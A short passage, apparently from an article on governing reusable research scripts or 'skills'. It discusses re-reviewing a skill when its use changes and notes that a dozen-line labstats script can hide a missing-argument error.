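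A skill's potential for harm can also grow after the first decision. A researcher may write a skill for a quick look at some data and use it months later for a published figure. The four-stage procedure requires a review for that change of use, even though the skill is the same. Most skills could then remain at the tested stage, and experts could spend their time on those that a group shares or that produce published results.

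Yang and colleagues also recommend more review for more complex changes. For scientific skills, length is a poor guide to complexity. The labstats script is only about a dozen lines long, and its mistake is a missing argument.
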